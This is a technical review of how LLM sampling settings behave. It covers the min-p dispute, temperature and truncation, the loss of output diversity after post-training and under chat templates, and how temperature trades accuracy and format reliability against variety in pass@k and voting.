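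Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p beats the other methods by a wide margin only where min-p itself scores worse than it does at other settings. At their best settings, basic sampling and top-p both scored 7.4 for quality and min-p scored 7.6, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3, so a reader who wants the best story has no strong reason to choose min-p.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the diversity score for min-p with m = 0.05 at T = 2. Nguyen and colleagues list it as 7.80, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.80 from the published data. A score of 7.80 would be the highest in the study and would suggest that min-p can trade some quality for extra variety. A score of 5.80 is lower than the 6.63 that the same cutoff received at T = 1, so the higher temperature would have reduced both quality and diversity. The current version of Nguyen and colleagues' paper still lists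 7.80. Either way, readers who see one story per setting can't judge how much repeated answers differ.

### Tests by other researchers

Troshin and colleagues came closer to measuring variety at equal quality. They drew 25 solutions per problem from Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of maths problems, varying the temperature separately for each sampler. They then plotted accuracy against the share of distinct phrases among the correct solutions, their measure of variety. Top-k, top-p, min-p and two other methods mostly followed the same curve, with no clear winner. This conflicts with the advantage for min-p that Nguyen and colleagues found on Mistral 7B, though the two tests used different models and measures of variety. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested open-ended requests such as stories and jokes, and found that min-p fell between top-k and top-p, with differences well within the spread of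 the results.

Troshin and colleagues used information that a probability cutoff lacks. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal numbers to recognise positions where a sampled token was likely to ruin the answer, and used greedy decoding there. Combined with min-p, this method gave a better balance of accuracy and variety than min-p alone, mainly at temperatures above 0.5.

The dispute extends to newer samplers. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) describes min-p as robust at high temperatures but sensitive to the choice of m, and proposes a rule with no parameters to set. The rule keeps every token whose probability is at least the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, which is also the chance that two runs pick the same token. In the shop example, that sum is 0.34 at T = 1, so the rule keeps only "closed". At T = 2 the sum falls to 0.24, and "shut" narrowly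 qualifies. A rule this strict should stay accurate at high temperatures.

In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) argues that Tan and colleagues repeated the mistakes of the min-p paper. Their main score averages accuracy over temperatures from 0.5 to 2, which favours any method whose accuracy drops only at high temperatures. On grade-school maths with Llama 2 7B, p-less scored 0.267, and top-p scored 0.264 once they had tried p = 0.4. Their human test compared p-less at T = 2 with default sampling at T = 1, so both the sampler and the temperature differed.

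An unfair comparison can also mislead research on other questions. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues used min-p to test whether a better decoding method would make models' answers less alike. With min-p, 81% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7, and they concluded that the problem must be fixed in training. Schaeffer objects that this experiment can't rule out a fix through decoding, because nobody had established that min-p increases variety.

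### How to compare two samplers

Even at the same temperature, the result of comparing samplers depends on which cutoffs the researcher pairs. In the second study of readers, at T = 2, min-p with m = 0.05 scored 6.0, which beat top-p = 0.95 (1.4) but lost to top-p = 0.9 (7.4).

In a fairer test, researchers try the same number of settings for every sampler and give each its own range of temperatures. They choose the best settings on one set of prompts and score them on another, so that settings that did well by luck gain no advantage. Basic sampling has only temperature to adjust, so it needs a finer grid of temperatures to match the number of settings tried for the others. The researchers then compare the highest quality each sampler reaches and, if variety is the goal, how varied its outputs are at the same quality. They should measure variety across many outputs per prompt and count only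 acceptable ones, as in Troshin and colleagues' test.

### The remaining case for min-p

The two sides disagree less about what happens at high temperatures than about how useful those settings are. Nguyen and colleagues accept that quality at high temperatures can be lower than at the best low-temperature settings. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that there is weak evidence that min-p helps at high temperatures. They do not claim that all samplers are equal, which they think needs more research. Both sides rely on models from 2024 or earlier.

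Min-p's main practical advantage is that quality drops less when the temperature is set too high. With m = 0.1, readers' quality scores went from 7.6 at T = 1 to 7.5 at T = 2 and 5.8 at T = 3, whereas quality under basic sampling had already collapsed at T = 2. This helps people who experiment with the temperature and have no time to retune the cutoff, but it matters much less near T = 1, where the samplers scored about the same.

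Min-p's popularity is weak evidence that it works better. In the reviewed version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues claimed that 54,000 software projects used min-p, a figure that three of the four reviewers and the area chair praised. They withdrew it because it came from a search for "min-p" that returned many false matches. Several major programs do offer min-p, but this only shows that it is easy to use.

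Nguyen and colleagues point to two uses of min-p that don't involve generating stories at T = 3. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, recommends m = 0.05 for its smallest version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to block very rare tokens. Tajwar and colleagues used min-p with T = 1.5 and m = 0.3 to generate varied training data for agents. Their cutoff is at least three times the one Nguyen and colleagues recommend for general use.

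## Why do some chat models respond so little to temperature?

Some chat models give much the same answer at a temperature of 0.2 as at 1.0, because post-training has given one continuation nearly all the probability. Raising the temperature narrows the gap between that continuation and the others, but a very wide gap stays wide until the temperature is high enough to cause errors. Other chat models' answers change clearly with temperature. The difference seems to depend on how developers trained the model, how the software formats the prompt, and what the user asks for.

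### A favourite with 99.9%

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.999 and a single alternative has 0.001, so the top token is 999 times as likely. At T = 2 that ratio shrinks to its square root, about 32, and the top token still has a probability of about 0.97. If a thousand alternatives share the 0.001 equally instead, each is still improbable at T = 2, but together they are about as likely as the top token. The table gives the top token's probability in both cases.

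| T | One rival | A thousand equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 99% | 91% |
| 2 | 97% | 50% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% |

Settings below 1 make almost no difference in either column. Above 1, the temperature either has little effect or gives many more tokens a real chance of being sampled. Most of those tokens are probably wrong, for the same reasons, given earlier, that raising the temperature adds errors faster than useful variety.

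Small changes in token probabilities add up over a long answer. Suppose 100 positions in a row each have two possible tokens, one of which has a 99.9% probability at T = 1. The sampler picks the more likely token every time in 90% of runs at T = 1, but in only 4% at T = 2. The wording would therefore change often at T = 2, but the meaning might not.

### The same model before and after post-training

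Some developers publish both a base model, trained only to predict text, and the chat model they made from it. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compared 15 such pairs, none with more than 8 billion parameters, by asking each model for a random whole number. Ansari calculated the probability of each number directly instead of sampling answers, so the results contain no sampling error.

An even choice among the numbers 1 to 30 gives each number a 3.3% probability. The "distance from even" in the table is the share of the probability that would have to move to make the choice even. It is 0 for an even choice and 0.967 for a model that always gives the same number.

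| Model | Distance, base | Distance, chat | Chance of 17, base | Chance of 17, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 3.1% | 99.96% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 6.9% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17.8% | 0.04% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 5.7% | 7.0% |

All 15 chat models spread their choices less evenly than their base models did, though SmolLM2 barely changed. Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of 99.96% at T = 1. If a single token decided the number, raising the temperature to 2 would still leave 17 with between 90% and 98%, depending on how the other numbers share the remaining 0.04%. The decoder explains little of this unevenness, since adding top-p = 0.95 at T = 1 typically moved a distribution only another 0.035 away from even.

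The models did not all favour the same number. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, but the chat version gives 15 a probability of 99.3% and almost never outputs 17. Because temperature never changes the order of the candidates, no temperature setting can make 17 the favourite again. Part of the difference between the base and chat versions could come from the prompts, since base models don't follow instructions reliably and Ansari had to prompt them differently, with two worked examples.

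In some ways post-training resembles a lower temperature. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that both reduce a model's entropy and make it worse at predicting human text, and that post-training changed larger models more. Raising the temperature can restore entropy without making the text more like human writing. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* found that a temperature of about 1.9 gave a model's continuations the same entropy as the training data, but fewer of them fell within the range of real continuations.

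### Which stage of post-training removes the variety?

Post-training has up to three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other, often through direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards, for example for correct solutions.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model, along three post-training routes. The "Think" route began by training on example answers written by two reasoning models. The "Instruct" route continued from the Think model's first stage with examples from a wider range of sources. The "RL-Zero" route trained the base model on rewards alone, without examples or preference pairs. The researchers sampled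 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, and measured variety in meaning as the average embedding distance between answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety.

| Route | Examples | Preference pairs | Rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
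| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The effect of preference training depended heavily on the training before it. It removed little variety from the Think model's answers, which already varied little, and much more from the Instruct model's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the answers of two similar teachers learns to reproduce their narrow range, and that DPO then pushes probability towards the kind of answer that is already most likely. They did not test this explanation separately, and all the evidence comes from one family of models.

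On story prompts, the Think model's wording became more varied while its stories became more alike in meaning. Its score for varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar difference in another series of models, where DPO lowered the average entropy per token by about a third, from 1.175 to 0.776, but reduced variety between whole answers much more.

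Some of the variety disappeared because the Think model made fewer mistakes, and wrong answers tend to be varied. On grade-school maths, it got 93% of problems right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. To see how much variety disappeared for other reasons, Karouzos and colleagues compared only the correct answers. On prompts that set rules for the format of the answer, 83% of the loss remained, but on one set of programming problems less than 10% remained. RL-Zero kept its variety partly because it improved less, scoring 50–61% on the grade-school maths problems.

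Loss of variety also makes repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's maths score from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points.

### Stories at twenty settings

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, varied the decoding settings on the Instruct version of the same 7-billion-parameter model. They had its checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning each write stories from prompts posted on a Reddit writing forum. They tried temperatures of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and combined each with top-p values of 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0.

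To measure similarity, a judge read one story and two others written for the same prompt, then picked which of the two was closer to the first in plot and themes. A model's self-similarity is how often the judge picked the story by the same model as the first, when one was available. The judge in this test was a small language model trained to imitate GPT-5's choices, and it agreed with human judges 77% of the time.

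Top-p had no consistent effect. Temperature clearly affected only the model whose training had stopped after supervised fine-tuning. With top-p at 0.9, its self-similarity fell from 99.2% at a temperature of 0.2 to 76.9% at 1.0, while the other two models' scores hardly changed. This fits the results of Karouzos and colleagues, where the Instruct model kept 62% of the base model's variety after supervised fine-tuning and only 39% after DPO. When the most likely token has 99.9% of the probability, none of the twenty settings can change the output much.

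The experiment only tested temperatures up to 1.0, so it can't show whether the DPO and reinforcement-learning models would have responded to higher ones. Self-similarity is also relative, because it depends on which other stories the judge could have picked. Even at 1.0, when the judge compared other stories with one by the fine-tuned model, it rarely found a human story more similar than another model's story.

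### The effect of the chat template

The same chat model can respond weakly to temperature in a chat and strongly elsewhere, because its probability is more concentrated in some contexts than in others. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured entropy at every token in five post-trained models and found that it was lower when they wrote the assistant's turns than when they wrote the user's. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web text. If only two tokens are possible, an entropy of 0.02 means that the likelier one has a probability of 99.7%, which would fall only to 95% at T = 2. An entropy of 1.74 corresponds to nearly six equally likely tokens. The web text differed from the chat answers both in who wrote it and in how the software presented it, so the medians don't show which difference mattered more.

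Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested how chat templates affect the variety of a model's answers. Chat software wraps each message in a template, a set of markers that show whether the user or the assistant is writing. The researchers gave five post-trained models the same instructions with and without the template, at T = 1 and top-p = 0.9. Across nine tasks, the answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, Llama-3-8B's average embedding distance was 0.38 without the template and 0.19 with it. When a model had to write 1,024 random news items, it produced mostly science news with the template, but also covered sport, health and politics without it.

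Raising the temperature increased variety both with and without the chat template, but much less with it. One reason may be that the template lowers entropy from the start of the answer, where the choice of topic or approach shapes everything that follows. The dialogue format matters more than the exact markers, since replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only part of the variety.

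Leaving out the template can make a model that was trained with it less accurate. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template, and it solved 39% of grade-school maths problems when they used the template and 24% when they didn't. A version trained on plain instructions instead solved 44% and gave more varied answers than the template version on most tasks. The mismatch between training and use, rather than the missing markers, apparently lowered accuracy on the maths problems. Many commercial services apply the template themselves, so their users can't remove it.

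### Models that do respond

Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, found that temperature strongly affected two chat models but had almost no effect on a third. They gave each model 490 cue words, such as "beach", and asked 100 times per cue for the first words that came to mind. They then compared the answers with those of about 100 people per cue. The table gives the average number of different first answers per cue, which was 38.4 for people.

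| T | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 24.6 | 16.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 33.8 | 27.5 | 2.6 |

At T = 1, Qwen answered "sand" to "beach" in all 100 runs, while 47% of people gave that answer. Mistral gave 17 different answers and people gave 30.

Mistral came close to the human count at T = 2, but its answers became less typical of people's. Rodriguez and colleagues scored how typical each answer was of people's answers to the same cue. People's own answers averaged 1.67. Mistral's average fell from 1.62 at T = 0.3 to 0.63 at T = 2, because many of its extra words were ones that people rarely or never gave. Qwen averaged about 2.5 at every temperature because it kept giving the most popular answer. No setting of any model matched people on both count and typicality.

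Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that larger models are more concentrated, which fits the finding that post-training changes larger models more. But the three models also come from different companies with different training methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Ansari's results show that size alone doesn't explain the difference. Gemma 3 1B, with a billion parameters, ended up almost as concentrated as a model can be (0.964), while the slightly larger SmolLM2 reached only 0.260. Training data and methods probably matter at least as much as size, though few developers publish enough detail to check.

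The effect of temperature also depends on the task. Qwen3-4B almost always gave 17 when asked for a random number, yet in programming tests by Fithian and colleagues it solved more problems within 100 attempts as the temperature rose to 2.6. A program has hundreds of tokens, so sampling has many more chances to pick a different one. Models can also respond differently to temperature on the same task, as Mistral Large and GPT-4.1 did when Nowak and colleagues had them label app release notes.

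### Do different models give the same answers?

Switching models may add little variety when one model keeps repeating itself. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers per request from each of 25 models, at T = 1 and top-p = 0.9. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own answers to a request was above 0.8 out of 1. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. For example, most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

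Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the sameness, because answers to the same request tend to score high even when their ideas differ. When the researchers compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20–32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction, but less than the raw scores indicate.

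Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how typical the metaphor example is by giving 15 newer models similar requests on 12 topics. "Time" was among the topics with the least varied answers, and the river appeared in 80% of the answers about it. Most of the rarer images came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85% used the river. The researchers agree that the models heavily favour one image, but conclude that without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell whether models are unusually alike.

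*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) makes that comparison for 23 models in 13 languages. The models' answers were more alike than people's in every language, although the study had only about three human authors to compare with each model's repeated answers. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models, so switching models added more variety than asking one model again.

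D K and Hatzel found the same order in stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For most models, the judge matched a story with another by the same model in 80–90% of comparisons. Given a model's story, the judge preferred a human story to one by a different model only 9–17% of the time. Human stories were much less alike. Given a human story, the judge picked another human story over a model's only 31% of the time. D K and Hatzel suggest that the leading models converge on an average story, which resembles any one person's story more than two people's stories resemble each other.

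## Does more variety mean less control?

Raising the temperature can reduce a user's control over one aspect of an answer without affecting the others. Control here means how reliably the output keeps to the facts, format, role or style the user asked for. At temperatures up to about 1, most models keep their accuracy and style, but unusable answers become more common on some tasks. If the user can check many answers and discard the bad ones, extra variety makes it more likely that one of them is right.

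### Accuracy between 0 and 1

Renze and Guven found in 2024 that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no effect on accuracy in multiple-choice problems, and several tests of newer models had similar results. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B, on 1,094 knowledge questions at temperatures of 0 and 1. Each model's share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. *LLM4Trust* found no clear link between temperature and accuracy on its trust-rating task either.

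Small samples can suggest a best temperature where there may be none. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that maths accuracy peaked at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.7, with 50 correct answers out of 156 at each. That was only one more than at temperature 0 and four more than at temperature 1.

Temperature does affect some models within this range. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on engineering tasks at temperatures from 0 to 1. Two Gemma 4 models hardly changed, and the others got worse as the temperature rose when they answered without reasoning first. gpt-oss:20b improved as the temperature rose when it reasoned at length before answering.

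Long reasoning gives greedy decoding more time to get stuck in a loop, which may be part of the explanation. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) shows the effect in a version of Qwen3-32B with weights compressed to two bits each. With greedy decoding, the model looped in 28.8% of its answers and got 60.6% right. At a temperature of 0.6, it looped in 18.0% and got 65.0% right. A smaller model compressed the same way looped almost every time at both settings, so randomness helped only the model that still mostly worked.

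Average accuracy can also stay steady while success rates on individual questions change sharply with temperature. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from four models on tests of code, maths and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. If greedy decoding solved the question, the success rate started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose. If it failed, the rate started at zero, rose to a single peak and then fell. Average accuracy barely changes when gains on the second kind of question roughly cancel losses on the first.

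### Collapse above 1

La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters just above the usual settings, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Each model answered 50 grade-school maths problems and 50 ten-option exam questions three times at each temperature. With no truncation, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on the exam questions between 0.7 and 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. The maths answers were about half as long, and only two models lost heavily on them.

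In all six fragile models, the share of outputs that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share that stated a wrong answer stayed flat or fell. For three of the six, the answers that finished at temperature 1.3 were about as accurate as those from greedy decoding. La Rosa also had another language model label a sample of the outputs without giving it their temperatures. That model labeled every Llama-3.1-8B output in the sample that hit the length limit at 1.3 as gibberish, and every one that hit it at 0.7 as sensible text that was cut off.

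Post-training affects how fragile a model is. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model, but a different developer post-trained Hermes, which lost 19 points of accuracy where Llama lost 38. It isn't clear from La Rosa's data which part of the training made the difference. The sturdier and more fragile groups differ only in the temperature at which accuracy starts to collapse. Without truncation, all three models that he tested up to a temperature of 2.0, including two from the sturdier group, lost more than half their accuracy.

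Truncation reduced this damage but otherwise did little to improve accuracy. On the sturdier models, no truncation rule improved accuracy at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0 by more than 3.3 points, averaged over differently compressed versions of each model. On the fragile models at 1.3, every rule helped, and the best rule for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. La Rosa identified the best rule after seeing the results, so a user who had to choose in advance would recover less. His exam questions were all about business, but on a second set covering 14 subjects, Llama-3.1-8B again lost far more accuracy than two sturdier models.

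### Format

A correct answer can still be useless if a program can't read it. La Rosa's prompts asked for a final sentence in a fixed form, such as "The final answer is 26". Mistral-7B left that sentence out of 26–32% of its maths answers at every temperature, so lowering the temperature would not have fixed the problem.

High temperature does become risky for format when one wrong token can make the output unusable. In the earlier example of 100 near-certain tokens, a run at T = 2 almost always contained at least one unlikely token. In a story, that token may change only the wording, but one misplaced bracket can make a data file unreadable. Also at T = 2, many outputs in the app-labelling study no longer contained a recognisable label.

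Published success rates for structured output can hide such failures. In *The Paradox of Stochasticity*, Evstafev (2025) had three small models invent people, with names and birth dates, in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Whenever an output was invalid, his program asked again, up to ten times, so the 889 people in his results are of little use for judging how often the format broke. They are more useful for judging variety. At temperatures from 0 to 1, 68% of the first names were "John" or "Jane" and 70% of the surnames were "Doe" or "Smith". The rarer names turned up mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, so raising the temperature to 1 did not produce the variety that a user would presumably want from it.

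### Roles and simulated opinions

Researchers who use models to imitate survey respondents want the answers to vary as much as people's do, and raising the temperature has both a benefit and a drawback for this purpose. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) gave Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, 193 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. They had it answer as members of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives, using two methods. One was a persona prompt, which told the model to answer as a member of the group. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of model add-ons trained on posts from Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions.

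The researchers drew 500 model answers per question and compared them with real answers from the same group. Their distance measure is 0 if the model's answers have the same distribution as people's and 1 if the two are as far apart as possible. On a five-point scale, for example, the distance is 0.25 if every person answers 2 and the model always answers 3. They measured spread as the variance of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, so the largest possible variance is 0.25.

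| T | Distance, persona prompt | Spread, persona prompt | Distance, OpinionGPT | Spread, OpinionGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.235 | 0.068 | 0.223 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.224 | 0.073 | 0.205 | 0.108 |
| 1.0 | 0.213 | 0.078 | 0.192 | 0.112 |

As the temperature rose, the answers became more varied and closer to those of the people surveyed, and fewer questions got the same reply in all 500 runs. But the share of invalid replies, which matched none of the permitted options, also rose markedly, especially for OpinionGPT. Williams and colleagues chose 0.9 as a compromise. At that temperature, 5–6% of replies to the persona prompts and 6–14% of OpinionGPT's replies were invalid, while at most 3% of answers from the people surveyed were missing.

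Raising the temperature had a small effect compared with other choices. Going from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the spread of the persona-prompted answers by 0.010, while switching to OpinionGPT at 0.6 increased it by 0.036. Reversing the order of the answer options moved the average answer by about 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, because the models tended to favour options later in the list. At the one temperature where Williams and colleagues checked, neither persona prompting nor OpinionGPT reproduced the correlations between people's answers to different questions.

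Raising the temperature does not necessarily change which way a model leans. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in which models choose between two options, compared temperature 0 with the setting that each vendor recommends. None of the eleven models' results differed significantly between the two settings on either of the test's two axes, and the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. This is compatible with the results of Williams and colleagues, because answers can vary more while their average stays the same. Survey questions are also an easy test of keeping to a role, since a model playing a character in a long conversation has many more chances to break character.

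### Style

In the largest comparison, temperature had no systematic effect on style. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of human-written English and Czech texts and compared each continuation with the rest of the original. They combined counts of features such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns into a few scales, including one for how much a text reads like a story. Outputs from the same model at temperatures of 0 and 1 usually scored similarly on these scales.

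Temperature did affect some models. When GPT-3.5 Turbo continued English text directly instead of answering as a chat assistant, it imitated the originals well at temperature 1 but ranked second to last of all the systems at temperature 0. In Czech, some models at temperature 0 repeated one sentence or paragraph endlessly, so the researchers had to exclude those runs. The finding of no effect therefore applies only to models that could write at both settings. In the failed cases, temperature 0 gave the user less control over style than sampling did.

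The prompt mattered more than temperature. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long instructions that ChatGPT used, its English style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style with a short prompt. They suggest that temperature affects what a text says more than it affects the scales they measured.

### Creativity

Software guides often describe temperature as the setting for creativity. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this idea in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), using stories that Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote in response to "Write a story." They chose 31 stories at seven temperatures from near 0 to 2, and 36 people rated them on five-point scales, judging novelty against the story that greedy decoding produced.

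Each one-unit increase in temperature raised the stories' novelty by about 0.3 points and lowered their clarity by about 0.24 points, so going from 0 to 2 raised novelty by roughly 0.6 points and lowered clarity by about 0.5. Both effects were only just statistically significant. Temperature had no clear effect on how typical the stories were or how well their sentences connected.

Those effects might have been larger with other settings. Peeperkorn and colleagues used top-k = 50 because the text would otherwise have deteriorated quickly. In the second reader study in the min-p dispute, stories generated at T = 2 without truncation scored close to the minimum for quality. The top-k cutoff also limits how much novelty a higher temperature can add, so the mild trade-off Peeperkorn and colleagues found applies to sampling with the least likely tokens already removed.

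Later work gives little more support to the idea that temperature controls creativity. In the earlier tests of Olmo 3, raising the temperature made stories less alike only for the version whose training stopped after supervised fine-tuning. Evstafev's results with fictional people point the same way.

### Many attempts, one success

The case for variety is strongest when a user can run several attempts and recognise a good one. If each independent attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

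pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Orly and colleagues describe two kinds of question. For example, greedy decoding might always solve question A and never solve question B, while sampling at a higher temperature might solve A in 80% of attempts and B in 10%.

| Method | Question A | Question B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, any number of attempts | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Higher temperature, one attempt | 80% | 10% | 45% |
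| Higher temperature, ten attempts | nearly 100% | 65% | 83% |

Greedy decoding is slightly better for a user who wants a single answer, but the higher temperature is far better for a user who can test ten, even though each answer is less reliable. The higher temperature lowers precision but raises recall.

The same reversal occurs with real scripts. Hassan, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for IT Automation Tasks*, had 14 open models write scripts for Ansible, a program that configures servers, and ran each script to see whether it worked. A temperature of 0.2 gave the best results when the models had one attempt, while temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8 gave better results when they had ten.

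The extra attempts still helped less than the formula might suggest. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, succeeded in 3.5% of single attempts, averaged over all settings. If every task had a 3.5% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts per task would solve 30% of the tasks. The actual figure was 12%, because the model solved a few tasks often and most of them never.

### Why a vote is different from a check

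Often nobody can check the answers, so the usual substitute is majority voting, which takes the most common one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) state in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* that, as the number of samples grows, majority voting approaches 100% accuracy only if the right answer is more probable than every other answer. For pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any sample is correct, it is enough that the right answer has a probability above zero.

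Suppose a question has two possible answers and the user draws eleven samples.

| Chance that one sample is right | Majority of eleven is right | At least one of eleven is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | more than 99.9% |
| 40% | 25% | 99.6% |

Voting tends to select whichever answer the model gives most often. It raises accuracy on the first question and lowers it on the second, and more samples would push the two results towards 100% and 0%. A higher temperature helps a vote only if it makes the right answer the most common one, not just more common than before.

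Wang and colleagues tested adding variety through the prompt as well as the temperature, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. On a set of short programming problems, the share solved at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100) generally rose as they raised the temperature from 0 to 1.4. Varying the instructions raised it further at each temperature, and the best result was 2.6% above the best from temperature alone. In another test, they had four different models write ideas for solving the problem and put these ideas into the prompts. With 100 attempts at a temperature of 0.6, the share of competition maths problems solved rose from 73% to 79%, and the share of programming problems from 91% to 95%.

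The variety had to be relevant, and ideas about the question itself worked best. Baking suggestions and word-for-word repeats of the question did not help. On another programming test, lines from a nonsense poem lowered pass@100 slightly, from 82.1% to 81.6%. On the maths problems, the varied prompts no longer gave a consistent improvement when the researchers used majority voting instead of checking.

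Pass@100 means little for multiple choice, though. Wang and colleagues report a rise from 79% to 87% on exam questions with up to ten options, but someone who guessed at random 100 times would almost certainly pick the right option at least once. The measure is useful for code because a test can pick out the working program, and for maths to the extent that solutions are easier to check than to find.

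### Choosing a temperature for a number of attempts

If hard questions need higher temperatures, spreading the attempts over several temperatures could help. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible spread for each number of attempts, and it beat any single fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Most of that advantage disappeared when they adjusted the single temperature to the number of attempts allowed.

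The first of their two reasons is that splitting the attempts between temperatures wastes some of them. Suppose two questions each have a best temperature at which 10% of attempts succeed, and no attempts succeed at the other question's best temperature. Five attempts at each temperature give a 41% chance of solving either question. If 4% of attempts succeed at a temperature in between, ten attempts there give only a 34% chance, so splitting is better. But if 6% succeed there, the chance is 46%, and the single temperature is better. Splitting generally helps only when the in-between temperature has less than about half the success rate of each question's best temperature. For most questions of similar difficulty, its success rate is higher than that.

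The second reason is that temperature matters mainly for questions of medium difficulty. With ten attempts, halving the success rate from 10% to 5% lowers pass@10 from 65% to 40%. Halving it from 50% to 25% lowers pass@10 only from 99.9% to 94%, and halving it from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers pass@10 only from 1% to 0.5%. The best temperature for ten attempts therefore depends mostly on the questions that take roughly ten attempts to solve. A user can tune the temperature to the number of attempts without knowing how hard each question is.

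### Which tasks show the trade-off

More variety reduces control most clearly when the output must take a fixed form and nobody filters it afterwards, as with survey replies, labels and data files. It also reduces control when a fragile model writes long answers above T = 1. Tests show little loss of control for knowledge questions at temperatures between 0 and 1, for the direction of a model's value choices, or for writing style, but many chat models also gain little variety. Stories become slightly more novel and slightly less clear, as long as a cutoff removes the worst tokens. For programs with reliable tests, raising the temperature makes each attempt less likely to be correct but makes a set of attempts more likely to include a correct one, until the attempts become so poor that the set gets worse too.

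The model matters as much as the task, and a user can test a model without knowing the right answers. La Rosa ran each model at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3 and checked whether the share of outputs that hit the length limit rose by at least 20 percentage points, or the share that ended with the required sentence fell by at least 20 points. Together, these two signs separated the fragile models from the sturdy ones in every run, including runs with four models that he tested only after setting the thresholds.

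## What can users do when a provider removes the settings?

By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stopped supporting a custom temperature or top-p on leading models. A developer who sends these models a temperature of 0 gets an error, or an answer produced with the company's own settings. Some smaller models still accept the settings, as does any model that people run themselves. Users of models that don't accept them need other ways to make answers more consistent or more varied.

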